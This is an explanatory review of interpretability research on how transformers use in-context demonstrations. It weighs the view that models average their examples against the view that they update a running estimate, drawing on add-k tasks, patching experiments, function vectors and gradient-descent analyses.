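# Does in-context learning average its demonstrations or build on them in sequence? Evidence from simple function-learning tasks

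## What a language model does with demonstrations, and what averaging and state mean

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its training set. Each example is a demonstration: one input together with its output. After the demonstrations comes the query, a new input for which the model must supply the output. A small case looks like this:

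`12→19#45→52#3→10#71→78#28→35#60→`

Every output is the input plus 7, so the right continuation is 67. The model isn't given the 7; it has to infer it from the five pairs and then add it to 60. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, call this family of tasks add-k, where k is the hidden integer. Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open model from Meta, answers about 87% of such five-shot (five-demonstration) prompts correctly.

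Researchers disagree about how the model arrives at k. On one account, it derives a difference from each pair separately (19 − 12, 52 − 45 and so on) and averages the results. On the other, what it derives from 45→52 already depends on 12→19, and each later pair builds on or corrects what came before. Both methods give k = 7 here and the same answer, 67, so telling them apart requires examining the computation inside the model.

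### How a transformer processes a prompt

Llama-3 is a transformer, as are most large language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for non-experts. The number 52 is a single token. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3-8B-instruct. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so 52 gets the same vector wherever it occurs.

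The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than overwriting it, so after ten layers the vector is the sum of the starting vector and ten layers' contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each token position has its own residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the one at the end of the prompt, here the final arrow, into a probability for every possible next token.

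Within a layer, one component (the multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Llama-3-8B-instruct has 32 of them per layer, 1,024 in all. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a plain account of what a head does. Take a head at the final arrow. From the residual stream there it computes a query vector (an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt). From the residual stream at every position up to that point it computes two more vectors, a key and a value. The query vector and a key together yield a score, which is high when the two match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the total to the residual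 stream at the arrow. In symbols, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

head output = Σⱼ aⱼ · zⱼW

Here zⱼ is the residual stream at position j as it enters the layer, sⱼ is that position's score, and W is a matrix that is the same for every prompt.

A head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones, so the computation at 52 can use 12, 19 and 45 but not 3→10. A head in layer 15 can use the other residual streams only as they are when they enter layer 15. It can't use what layers 15 to 32 add at an earlier position, even when the model has already computed it.

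### Four grades, from plain averaging to state

A head at the final arrow takes a weighted sum over some two dozen positions. Group the terms by demonstration, leave aside what comes from the query and the separators, and the head's output is a pooled estimate of the task:

pooled estimate = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

The signal vᵢ is the vector the head takes from demonstration i, and wᵢ is that signal's weight. In add-k, for example, we can think of vᵢ as the vector that represents "add 7". "The model averages" can mean several things, depending on what determines the weights and signals.

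| Grade | The weight wᵢ depends on | The signal vᵢ depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | nothing, or the pair's place in the prompt | pair i alone |
| Selective averaging | also the content of pair i, or the query | pair i alone |
| Reweighted averaging | also the other demonstrations | pair i alone |
| Stateful computation | any of these | pair i and the pairs before it |

A faulty demonstration shows how these accounts differ. If the third pair reads 3→12, the five differences are 7, 7, 9, 7 and 7. Plain averaging with equal weights gives 7.4, if the vectors behave like the numbers they stand for, which they may not. Selective averaging might give more weight to 71→78 because 71 is close to the query 60, but it cannot single out the faulty pair, because 3→12 correctly demonstrates adding 9 and looks wrong only when compared with the others. Reweighted averaging can single it out.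 v₃ still stands for 9, but w₃ shrinks because the other four pairs are inconsistent with it. Under stateful computation, v₃ itself changes. Because two pairs with a difference of 7 precede 3→12, v₃ might stand for a value nearer 8, or for something that counteracts the surplus. If the faulty pair comes first, that effect must vanish because no pairs precede it.

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so raising the score of one pair lowers the weights of all the others. If this counted as reweighting, selective averaging could never occur. Selective and reweighted averaging should therefore be distinguished by the ratios between weights. The model is reweighting if a change to pair 1 changes the ratio of w₂ to w₃. If w₂ and w₃ shrink by the same factor, the change comes only from normalization.

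Stateful computation is a broader idea than a running estimate of k. The signal from the third pair might depend on earlier pairs only because those pairs establish that the prompt contains numbers and that outputs follow arrows. Showing that the model holds a provisional k and corrects it is therefore harder than showing that vᵢ depends on earlier demonstrations. Hu and colleagues make the harder claim when they propose "stateful dynamics" for add-k. The grades describe how the model reaches its answer, and different grades can give the same answer. For example, a running mean, updated pair by pair, ends at the same number as an ordinary mean.

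### Why the architecture does not settle the matter

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information across positions, and each head outputs a weighted sum of values. In the first layer, this means the heads can only average the demonstrations, because each value comes from a token's starting vector. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the data at that stage as "computed in ignorance of the rest of the text". From the second layer on, a value may contain anything that earlier heads have written at its position, so the weighted sum need not be an average of the demonstrations.

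In add-k, some such writing is hard to avoid, because the token 52 alone does not determine k. For the vector at 52 to hold the difference 7, an earlier head must have copied information from 45 to it. But a head at 52 that can read 45 can also read 12 and 19, the previous pair. The architecture allows it to fetch only its own pair's input or to fetch something from the previous pair as well, and its trained weights determine which it does. Both accounts are therefore compatible with a formula that contains a sum, and they disagree about what information went into each term.

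Elhage and colleagues distinguish which positions a head draws on from what it moves from them. An earlier head can change a later head's attention weights by influencing the later head's query vector or keys, or change the content it moves by influencing its values. Information about other demonstrations produces reweighted averaging when it enters through the query vector or keys, and stateful computation when it enters through the values. Reweighting does not require information to move between demonstrations. For example, one head could collect a first estimate of k at the final arrow, and a head some layers higher could use that estimate in its query vector to give more weight to the pairs consistent with it.

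A value that can carry context may not do so. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in which the values in some layers depended only on the token. In a 12-layer model, context-free values in the last four layers lowered the prediction error from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, but reusing the first layer's values in all twelve layers raised it to 0.872. A larger model of 780 million parameters, with context-free values in the last third of its layers, also scored better on average over 21 benchmarks. In such a layer, the value at 52 would depend only on 52 and contain no information about 45, so a head there could not get k from it. These models were built for the experiment, which did not test demonstrations, so the results don't show what the values in Llama-3 contain. But they give reason to doubt that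 a model uses context in its values just because the standard design supplies it.

"State" also means something different in a transformer than in a recurrent network, the older design for processing text. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes the general form of a recurrent network, in which each layer takes the current token's vector and the hidden state from the previous step and outputs a new hidden state. A running estimate of k could naturally be stored in that hidden state. A transformer has no hidden state that it updates this way. It keeps the keys and values from earlier tokens' positions, which *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats as the model's memory state. Each new token adds its own keys and values without changing the old ones. For a transformer, then, "state" means what earlier layers have written at earlier positions.

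A later demonstration therefore cannot change the vectors at an earlier one. If the signal from 12→19 is slightly off, that error remains. The model can compensate only by adding an offsetting signal at a later position, or by giving the signal from 12→19 less weight when the head at the final arrow pools the signals.

The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence. Suppose that each pair refines the finished estimate of the pair before it. If the estimate from the first pair reaches the second in some layer, the third can receive the refined version only in a higher layer, so each handover takes at least one layer. Five demonstrations fit easily into 32 layers, but a hundred do not, so a model of that size cannot handle a hundred-shot prompt by updating strictly pair by pair. The same restriction makes training fast, because it lets the model process all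 positions of a text in parallel. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that tracking a state indefinitely, with an arbitrary rule for updating it, requires a sequential dependency that rules out such parallel training.

Some current models mix the two designs. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) studies models in which some layers are recurrent and keep one matrix per head, which they update at every token. These layers have a memory cell in the old sense, so findings about Llama-3 may not carry over to them.

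### Patching and ablation

To find out what a weight or a value depends on, researchers change something inside the model and observe the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain the basic method, activation patching, with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the internal vectors, then runs the second prompt and replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, the saved vector was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

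Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a vector from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the behavior. Putting a vector from a spoiled run into a good one tests whether the behavior needs the vector that was replaced. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If the answer requires both A and B, breaking A removes the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, breaking A alone appears to have no effect.

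Ablation removes information without importing any from a particular second prompt. The experimenter sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. Averaging works well for add-k. Hu and colleagues replace a head's output with its mean over all values of k, which removes the head's information about k but keeps information that doesn't depend on k, such as that the answer should be a number. The main problem with ablation is that other heads can compensate for the missing one, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the head did nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda report cases of such compensation, and in one study the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss.

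The most direct way to test for averaging or state is to cut the link between two positions while leaving both otherwise intact. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* with Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. They build a corrupted prompt with random words in place of the inputs and outputs. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replace the keys and values that attention heads at B read from A with those from the corrupted prompt. Every other position still receives the originals. Researchers can then cut all links between different demonstrations, keep the links from each input to its own output and from each output to the final token, and measure how much of the performance remains. If nearly all of it does, reading each demonstration separately is enough for that task.

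Experiments that change one site at a time can miss interactions that matter to this dispute. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that shifts the answer's score by 0.5 would still do so after an upstream head had changed. Patching single heads generally cannot answer this. The same limitation applies when testing whether the third pair's contribution depends on the first. Under plain averaging the effects add, so altering pairs 1 and 3 together moves the pooled estimate by the sum of the two separate shifts. Under reweighting or state, the combined shift would normally differ from that sum, but altering only one pair at a time would not reveal the difference.

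Kadu and colleagues compared the two procedures in 185 runs on three models. In 171 of those runs, the interaction they had predicted from the connection between the two sites was more than ten times as visible under joint patching. Interactions can still be small. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, changing an upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Parts are sometimes nearly independent, but confirming this requires an experiment with two changes.

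### Why the experiments use simple functions

Much early work on in-context learning used classification, such as labeling reviews as positive or negative, which is a poor setting for studying how a model combines its demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models of the time, up to GPT-3, sixteen demonstrations each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with average drops of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The demonstrations helped by showing which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. A model can succeed this way without extracting a rule from the demonstrations, so its success doesn't show whether it would average rules if it extracted them.

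Word-mapping tasks are better, but the query alone can suggest the answer. Given country–capital pairs and the query "France", a model might answer "Paris" because that word is associated with "France" regardless of the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues raise the same problem with product–company pairs such as "iPhone 5→apple". In add-k, the query doesn't reveal the task, since 60 is as good an input for adding 7 as for adding 23. Their inputs run from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30, giving thirty tasks whose prompts differ only in how much is added to each input. Anything inside the model that varies with k, once the experimenter averages over inputs, must have come from the demonstrations. The signal from each pair should also represent a known number, so the experimenter can check whether it does, even in a prompt whose pairs deliberately conflict.

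In add-k, a single correct pair determines k, so a model can interpret each pair without the others. Word pairs are often ambiguous. Singapore→Singapore could illustrate copying or naming capitals, and another pair, such as France→Paris, is needed to tell which. A model therefore has more to gain in word-pair tasks from using earlier demonstrations to interpret later ones. If reading pairs separately is enough for any task, it should be enough for add-k, but finding that it is would not show that it is enough for tasks with ambiguous pairs.

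## The view that demonstrations are read separately and averaged

### One vector in place of a prompt

The averaging view draws heavily on the finding that a single vector can stand in for a whole set of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model first turns the demonstrations into a vector θ that represents the rule, then applies θ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. An ordinary run doesn't separate these two stages, because every layer at the final arrow can read both the demonstrations and the query, so the experimenters separated them by patching. For the demonstrations Apple→Red and Lime→Green and the query Corn, they first ran the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, Plum, and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn→" alone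 and replaced the residual stream at its arrow, at the same layer, with the saved vector, so that the remaining layers had access to Corn and θ but not to the demonstrations.

Over 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms and capitals, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy in seven models, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when θ conflicts with the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense but the injected θ was for turning them into gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. In two similar conflicts, one between letter tasks and one between list tasks, the model followed the injected task 77% and 78% of the time. They described the process as "compressing" the demonstrations into one vector.

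Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such a vector to particular attention heads. They first recorded each head's output at the last token and averaged it over many prompts for the same task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled outputs, and so showed no rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average for the task. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they added up the average outputs of the top ten to get the function vector.

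They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations, about a third of the way up the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures include only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

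The accuracy of function vectors in newer models varies by task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports results for twelve tasks in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2. Accuracy was 100% on six of the tasks, including plurals and capitals of countries, but 36% on flipping the sentiment of a text. In a base Mistral model, accuracy on capitalizing a word was only 6%.

Injecting a function vector can start a task, but this doesn't show that the model needs the heads the vector came from. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether it does in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using ablation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared these function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many researchers had thought induction heads were the main mechanism of few-shot learning.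 Some heads score high as both kinds, so they spared the top heads of one kind while removing the other. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing heads at random.

The demonstrations therefore affect the answer largely through a compact summary that a few attention heads carry. This fits averaging well, because the heads that Todd and colleagues found put most of their attention on the demonstrations' outputs, and a head computes a weighted sum. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. But a model that updated a running estimate would also end up with one vector. Todd and colleagues also did the averaging in their method themselves, and they averaged over prompts, not over the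 demonstrations within a prompt.

It is also uncertain how much of the rule such a vector contains. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish attention heads that recognize which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that pick the right one for the query. Induction heads overlap mostly with the recognizing heads. The outputs of the recognizing heads make effective task vectors because a prompt without demonstrations doesn't indicate the possible answers. The heads that pick the answer attend more to the query. For classification, then, a vector could recover much of the accuracy while carrying little of the mapping from inputs to labels. Todd and colleagues used tasks that are harder to explain this way, and they could not reconstruct a working function vector from the likely output words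 alone.

### An average as one step of gradient descent

The averaging view also has a mathematical basis. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces that error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simplified attention layer can reproduce one such step on the demonstrations without changing the model's own weights.

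The simplification is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Suppose each position holds a whole demonstration, with a vector xᵢ as input and a number yᵢ as output, and the last position holds the query q. Choose the layer's matrices so that the score compares the inputs, xᵢ·q, and the value carries the output multiplied by a constant η. The layer then predicts

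ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

Now forget attention and fit a linear rule, y = w·x, to the same demonstrations. The squared error and its gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

At the starting point w = 0, the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η against it gives

w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for the query is w₁·q, which equals the output of the attention layer.

For example, if the hidden rule is to double the input, the demonstrations could be 1→2, −1→−2 and 2→4, with 3 as the query. The products yᵢxᵢ are 2, 2 and 8, which sum to 12. With η = 1/6, one step gives w₁ = 2 and a prediction of 6. The attention layer multiplies each yᵢ by the product of xᵢ and the query, which gives 2·(1·3) = 6, −2·(−1·3) = 6 and 4·(2·3) = 24. These sum to 36, and a sixth of that is also 6.

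The value η = 1/6 suits these pairs because their squared inputs sum to 6.

Training fixes one value of η for all prompts. If the third pair were 1→2 instead, the same layer would compute w₁ = 1 and predict 3, half the right answer. The method works better on add-k. Fitting y = x + k by one step from k = 0, with η equal to one over the number of pairs, gives exactly the mean of the differences yᵢ − xᵢ, whatever the inputs are.

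This is an average because the step starts from zero, where the error on each pair is −yᵢ, so each term depends on only one pair. Models with several layers can take several steps, and from the second step on, the error on each pair would also depend on what the other pairs had contributed. The single step counts as plain averaging if the layer is described as computing w₁, with signals yᵢxᵢ and equal weights. In the attention layer's own form, the signals are yᵢ and the weights xᵢ·q depend on the query, so the averaging is selective. Both descriptions give the same prediction, regardless of the order of the pairs.

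Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on regression problems and found that the layers' predictions matched one gradient step almost perfectly. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved why training should lead to this result. They assumed that the inputs and hidden weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and that the outputs contain some noise. Under these assumptions, the layer settings with the lowest expected error produce the sum above, for a particular η. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer inserts a fixed matrix between xᵢ and q. Training sets this matrix once for all prompts, so it doesn't make one demonstration's weight depend on another. Under mild conditions, the best layer takes one gradient step toward a linear fit even when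 the true rule is nonlinear.

The theorem identifies the best predictor this layer can compute, but the best possible predictor for these problems is ridge regression, which multiplies the sum by the inverse of a matrix built from all the inputs in the prompt. When inputs have two or more dimensions, that inverse changes how much the pairs count relative to one another, so ridge regression is a form of reweighted averaging. One linear layer can't compute it, but a deep model might. The proof also places xᵢ and yᵢ in the same token, whereas in an add-k prompt an input such as 12 and its output 19 are at different positions. A real model must first combine them, and von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers do this in their early layers.

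### With softmax, similar demonstrations count for more

Real models do use softmax. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) had already split softmax attention into a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and a normalizing factor. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, worked out the corresponding gradient step for classification. Let yᵢ be a list with a 1 for the demonstration's class and 0 for every other class, and let all inputs have length 1. One layer of softmax attention can then compute

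class scores = c · Σᵢ yᵢ exp(a xᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(a xⱼ·q)

where a and c are constants that training sets. The numerator is one gradient step from zero, with a kernel in place of the inner product. For inputs of length 1, exp(a xᵢ·q) falls off with the distance between xᵢ and q like a bell curve, and a sets its width. Each demonstration thus adds to the score of its own class, and adds more if it lies near the query.

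The denominator is the ordinary softmax normalization, which does not change the ratios between weights, so the formula is still selective averaging. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the denominator as a learning rate that adapts to the context, because it shrinks the step when many demonstrations lie near the query.

The experiments used 100 points, each labeled according to the nearest of five hidden class vectors. Trained one-layer softmax models gave almost the same predictions as the formula with fitted a and c. Linear attention did worse where a class occupied a small, dense region, because many moderately close points of another class could outweigh the few that were very close. Some softmax models instead attended to the most distant points and ruled out their labels. This is still a weighted sum over separate demonstrations, although it doesn't resemble ordinary averaging.

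### When an average loses nothing

A more general argument comes from statistics. If someone draws the demonstrations independently for the same rule, their order carries no information about the rule, and the best possible predictor ignores it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use this to justify a transformer that does nothing but average across demonstrations:

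ŷ = ρ( (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ), q )

The encoder φ turns each pair into a list of m nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The model averages the n lists, and the decoder ρ combines the result with the query. Both φ and ρ are networks and can be highly nonlinear. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, with enough features and training prompts, such a model comes arbitrarily close to the best predictor for a broad class of regression problems.

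This makes averaging more capable than taking the mean of the differences. In the add-7 prompt whose third pair is wrongly 3→12, φ could put a 1 in one slot for each "add 7" pair and in a second slot for the "add 9" pair. The average over the five pairs would then hold 0.8 in the first slot and 0.2 in the second. A decoder that picked the larger entry would answer 67, whereas the mean difference would give 67.4. The faulty pair would not affect the answer, even though the model had not lowered its weight or changed its signal. A correct answer despite one bad demonstration therefore does not prove that the model uses reweighting or state.

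Wakayama and Suzuki acknowledge that if the demonstrations depend on one another, the best predictor may depend on their order, and uniform averaging may fall short. Even when averaging would suffice for a task, a trained language model may do something else.

### A circuit that encodes, pools and decodes

Small trained transformers sometimes learn nearly this design. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, here ten, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each pair of neighboring states in the sequence serves as a demonstration of the chain's transitions, and the current state serves as the query.

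To find the circuit, the researchers cut one connection between components at a time, replacing what passed along it with its average, and measured how far the predictions moved. When the training set contained few chains, the surviving circuit had three stages. The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the multi-layer perceptron above it encodes the two states as a pair. The second attention layer spreads its attention widely over the sequence and averages the pair encodings. The last perceptron combines that average with the current state and produces the prediction. In symbols, with λ as the encoder and ψ as the decoder:

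φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Gibson and colleagues then tested the average by patching. They ran the model on a sequence from chain A but replaced its average, φₙ, with the average from a chain B sequence. The model's predictions for the next state followed B's transition probabilities from the current state in A's sequence.

The encoding λ has to combine the two states in each pair nonlinearly before the model averages, or the average loses the information about which state follows which. For example, the states A and B each make up half of both AABBAABB… and ABABABAB…. A linear encoding adds a term for the first state in a pair to a term for the second, so its average depends only on how often each state occurs and is the same for both sequences. An encoding with a separate slot for each of AA, AB, BA and BB averages to a quarter in every slot for the first sequence,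 and to a half each for AB and BA in the second.

Add-k is a special case in which even a linear encoding would be enough to recover k. In the prompt 12→19, 45→52, 3→10, 71→78, 28→35, the outputs average 38.8 and the inputs 31.8, a difference of 7, which is k. In principle, a model could find k this way without matching any output to its input.

The Markov study is the clearest evidence that training can produce an averaging circuit, but its setting favors averaging. The circuit needs one layer to form the pairs and another to pool them, so a two-layer model has little capacity left for a running estimate. The circuit also appears in models that have memorized a small set of chains and only need to identify which one generated the input. With many chains, an induction head forms instead. It also averages, but only over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

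### Averaging on purpose

If language models don't need links between demonstrations, it should be possible to process each demonstration in a separate run and average the results. Two methods do this. In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) run the model on each demonstration alone, save the outputs of the attention and perceptron blocks at the demonstration's last token in every layer, and average them over the demonstrations. They then mix these averages into the corresponding outputs when the model processes the query. Four numbers per layer control the mixture and are learned in a short round of training on the same demonstrations.

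On nine classification tasks with Llama2-7b, the averaging method had a mean score of 75.12%, against 76.37% for ordinary few-shot prompting and 58.13% for the query alone. The first two scores are close only because of Subj, a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, where ordinary prompting scored 52.56% and the averaging method 73.84%. Over the other eight tasks, ordinary prompting averaged 79.3% and the method 75.3%. The method's largest losses were in classifying emotions (63.72%, against 75.48% for ordinary prompting) and the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2 (87.68%, against 94.44%).

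A further test weakens the support for averaging. When Li and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels before computing the vectors, accuracy hardly changed, but random labels in the training round lowered it substantially. The mapping from texts to labels therefore seems to come mostly from the trained numbers, and the averaged vectors may supply little more than the topic, the format and the set of labels.

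Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) need no such training in *Batch-ICL*. With four demonstrations, they run the model four times, each time on one demonstration followed by the real query. They average the four attention outputs at the last position in one layer, insert the average into a run on the query alone, and complete that run. They choose the layer using validation data. The table gives their accuracies for Llama 2, in percent.

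| Task | 7B, ordinary | 7B, averaged | 13B, ordinary | 13B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 54.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| QNLI (inference) | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| AGNews (topic) | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 40.5 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Averaging beats ordinary prompting in every comparison except English–French translation, but mostly where ordinary prompting does poorly, with several scores near chance. By contrast, Li and colleagues, who used five demonstrations per class, got 94.44% on SST-2 and 85.68% on AGNews from ordinary prompting of the 7B model. On translation, where ordinary prompting worked well, averaging scored slightly lower, with 65.91 BLEU against 66.38 for the 7B model and 67.63 against 67.88 for the 13B.

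Zhang and colleagues think that in ordinary prompting, earlier demonstrations influence what the model takes from later ones, as when a network trains on one example at a time, and that this is why order matters. They propose averaging as an improvement on this sequential process. A variant that lets the demonstrations interact sometimes did better than averaging alone. It feeds the pooled result back into the separate runs and pools again in the next layer. With three demonstrations on SST-2, four such rounds raised the 7B model from 60.49% to 67.77%, while the 13B model stayed at about 71%.

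### What the view predicts

If the model only averages, moving a demonstration can change its weight but not its signal. Order then matters only if the weights vary by position and the signals differ. A faulty add-k pair might do more harm at the end of the prompt than at the start, but the harm should depend on its position, not on which pairs come before it. Zhang and colleagues found that the worst order of two to five SST-2 demonstrations brought ordinary prompting close to chance, while the best order did far better than the average one. This result is hard to reconcile with equal weights, but it doesn't rule out averaging with weights that vary steeply by position, since the demonstrations carry different labels.

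The averaging view also predicts that encoding the demonstrations separately should not reduce accuracy, even when some pairs are ambiguous. If Singapore→Singapore supports copying and naming capitals equally, and France→Paris supports only naming capitals, the average favors naming capitals, even though neither pair influenced how the model encoded the other. Neither method above tests this prediction cleanly, because both also change how the information reaches the query. Cutting the connections between demonstrations, as Bakalova and colleagues do, is a better test.

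## The view that later demonstrations update an estimate built from earlier ones

On this view, a model working through an add-k prompt has a provisional value of k after the first pair, and each later pair corrects it. The usual form of such a correction is the error-driven update:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (value shown − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the error. In add-k, each pair's value is its output minus its input. Suppose five pairs have values of 7, 7, 12, 7 and 7, and the third is faulty. Their average is 8. The table compares two versions of the update, both starting from an estimate of 0. One keeps the rate at 0.5, and the other uses a rate of 1/t for pair number t.

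| Value shown | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at rate 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 8.63 | 7.81 | 7.41 |
| Change | +3.5 | +1.75 | +3.38 | −0.81 | −0.41 |
| Estimate at rate 1/t | 7 | 7 | 8.67 | 8.25 | 8 |
| Change | +7 | 0 | +1.67 | −0.42 | −0.25 |

At the fixed rate, recent pairs affect the estimate more than earlier ones. If the faulty pair comes last, the estimate ends at 9.28 instead of 7.41. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, recommends a fixed rate for quantities that drift, such as grocery prices. It also notes that the estimate doesn't converge to the average when the values vary.

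At the rate 1/t, the update gives exactly the average. If the old estimate m is the mean of t − 1 values, they sum to (t − 1)m. Adding a new value d and dividing by t gives m + (d − m)/t, which is the same update. The final estimate is 8 wherever the faulty pair appears, so a model whose answers don't depend on order may still be keeping a running estimate.

Sensitivity to order doesn't show that the model keeps a running estimate either. The fixed-rate update is equivalent to a weighted sum in which the last pair has weight 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Averaging with those weights also gives 7.41, and 9.28 with the faulty pair last. The two accounts differ only in what each pair contributes during the computation. Under equal-weight averaging, the second pair contributes as much as the first. Under the update at rate 1/t, the second pair contributes nothing because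 the estimate is already 7, and the pairs after the faulty one contribute negative amounts. Those negative contributions are the self-correction that Hu and colleagues propose for add-k, and finding them requires looking inside the model.

There is a decent reason to expect a language model to update its earlier estimate with each new demonstration. It is trained to predict every next token, so at the arrow after 45 it already has to predict 52 from only one earlier pair, 12→19. Some estimate of k is therefore useful at the second arrow, and the computation at the token 52 could compare that prediction with the actual token. But the same attention heads run at every arrow. If they can pool all earlier pairs at the last arrow, they can do the same at each of the others without any extra components, and no arrow needs the estimate from the one before.

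### Error signals in language models

Some evidence for error-driven learning comes from ordinary English sentences. English allows both "The nurse handed the patient a cup" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient", and reading one form makes a model more likely to use the same form in the next sentence. Verbs differ in which form they usually take. If the model learns from its errors, a form that is unusual for its verb should shift the model's later preferences more than a common one does. Psychologists find this pattern in people, call it the inverse frequency effect, and take it as a sign of error-driven learning.

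Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the effect in 92,400 sentence pairs. They plotted the model's preference for the "to" form after the first sentence against how strongly that sentence's verb favors it. Error-driven learning predicts a downward slope. When the recipient was a pronoun and the first sentence used the form without "to", the slope was clearly below zero in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (−0.086), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (−0.099) and GPT-3 (−0.078). In three GPT-2 models, the slopes were between −0.007 and −0.037, too close to zero to count as evidence of the effect. Without pronouns, the 95% intervals included zero for every model.

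Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. But their test used a single earlier sentence, so the expectation it violated came from training rather than from another demonstration. A model that processed each demonstration independently, and was influenced more by surprising ones, would produce the same slopes. The finding supports the claim that larger prediction errors cause larger updates, but it does not test whether the model carries a running estimate from one demonstration to the next.

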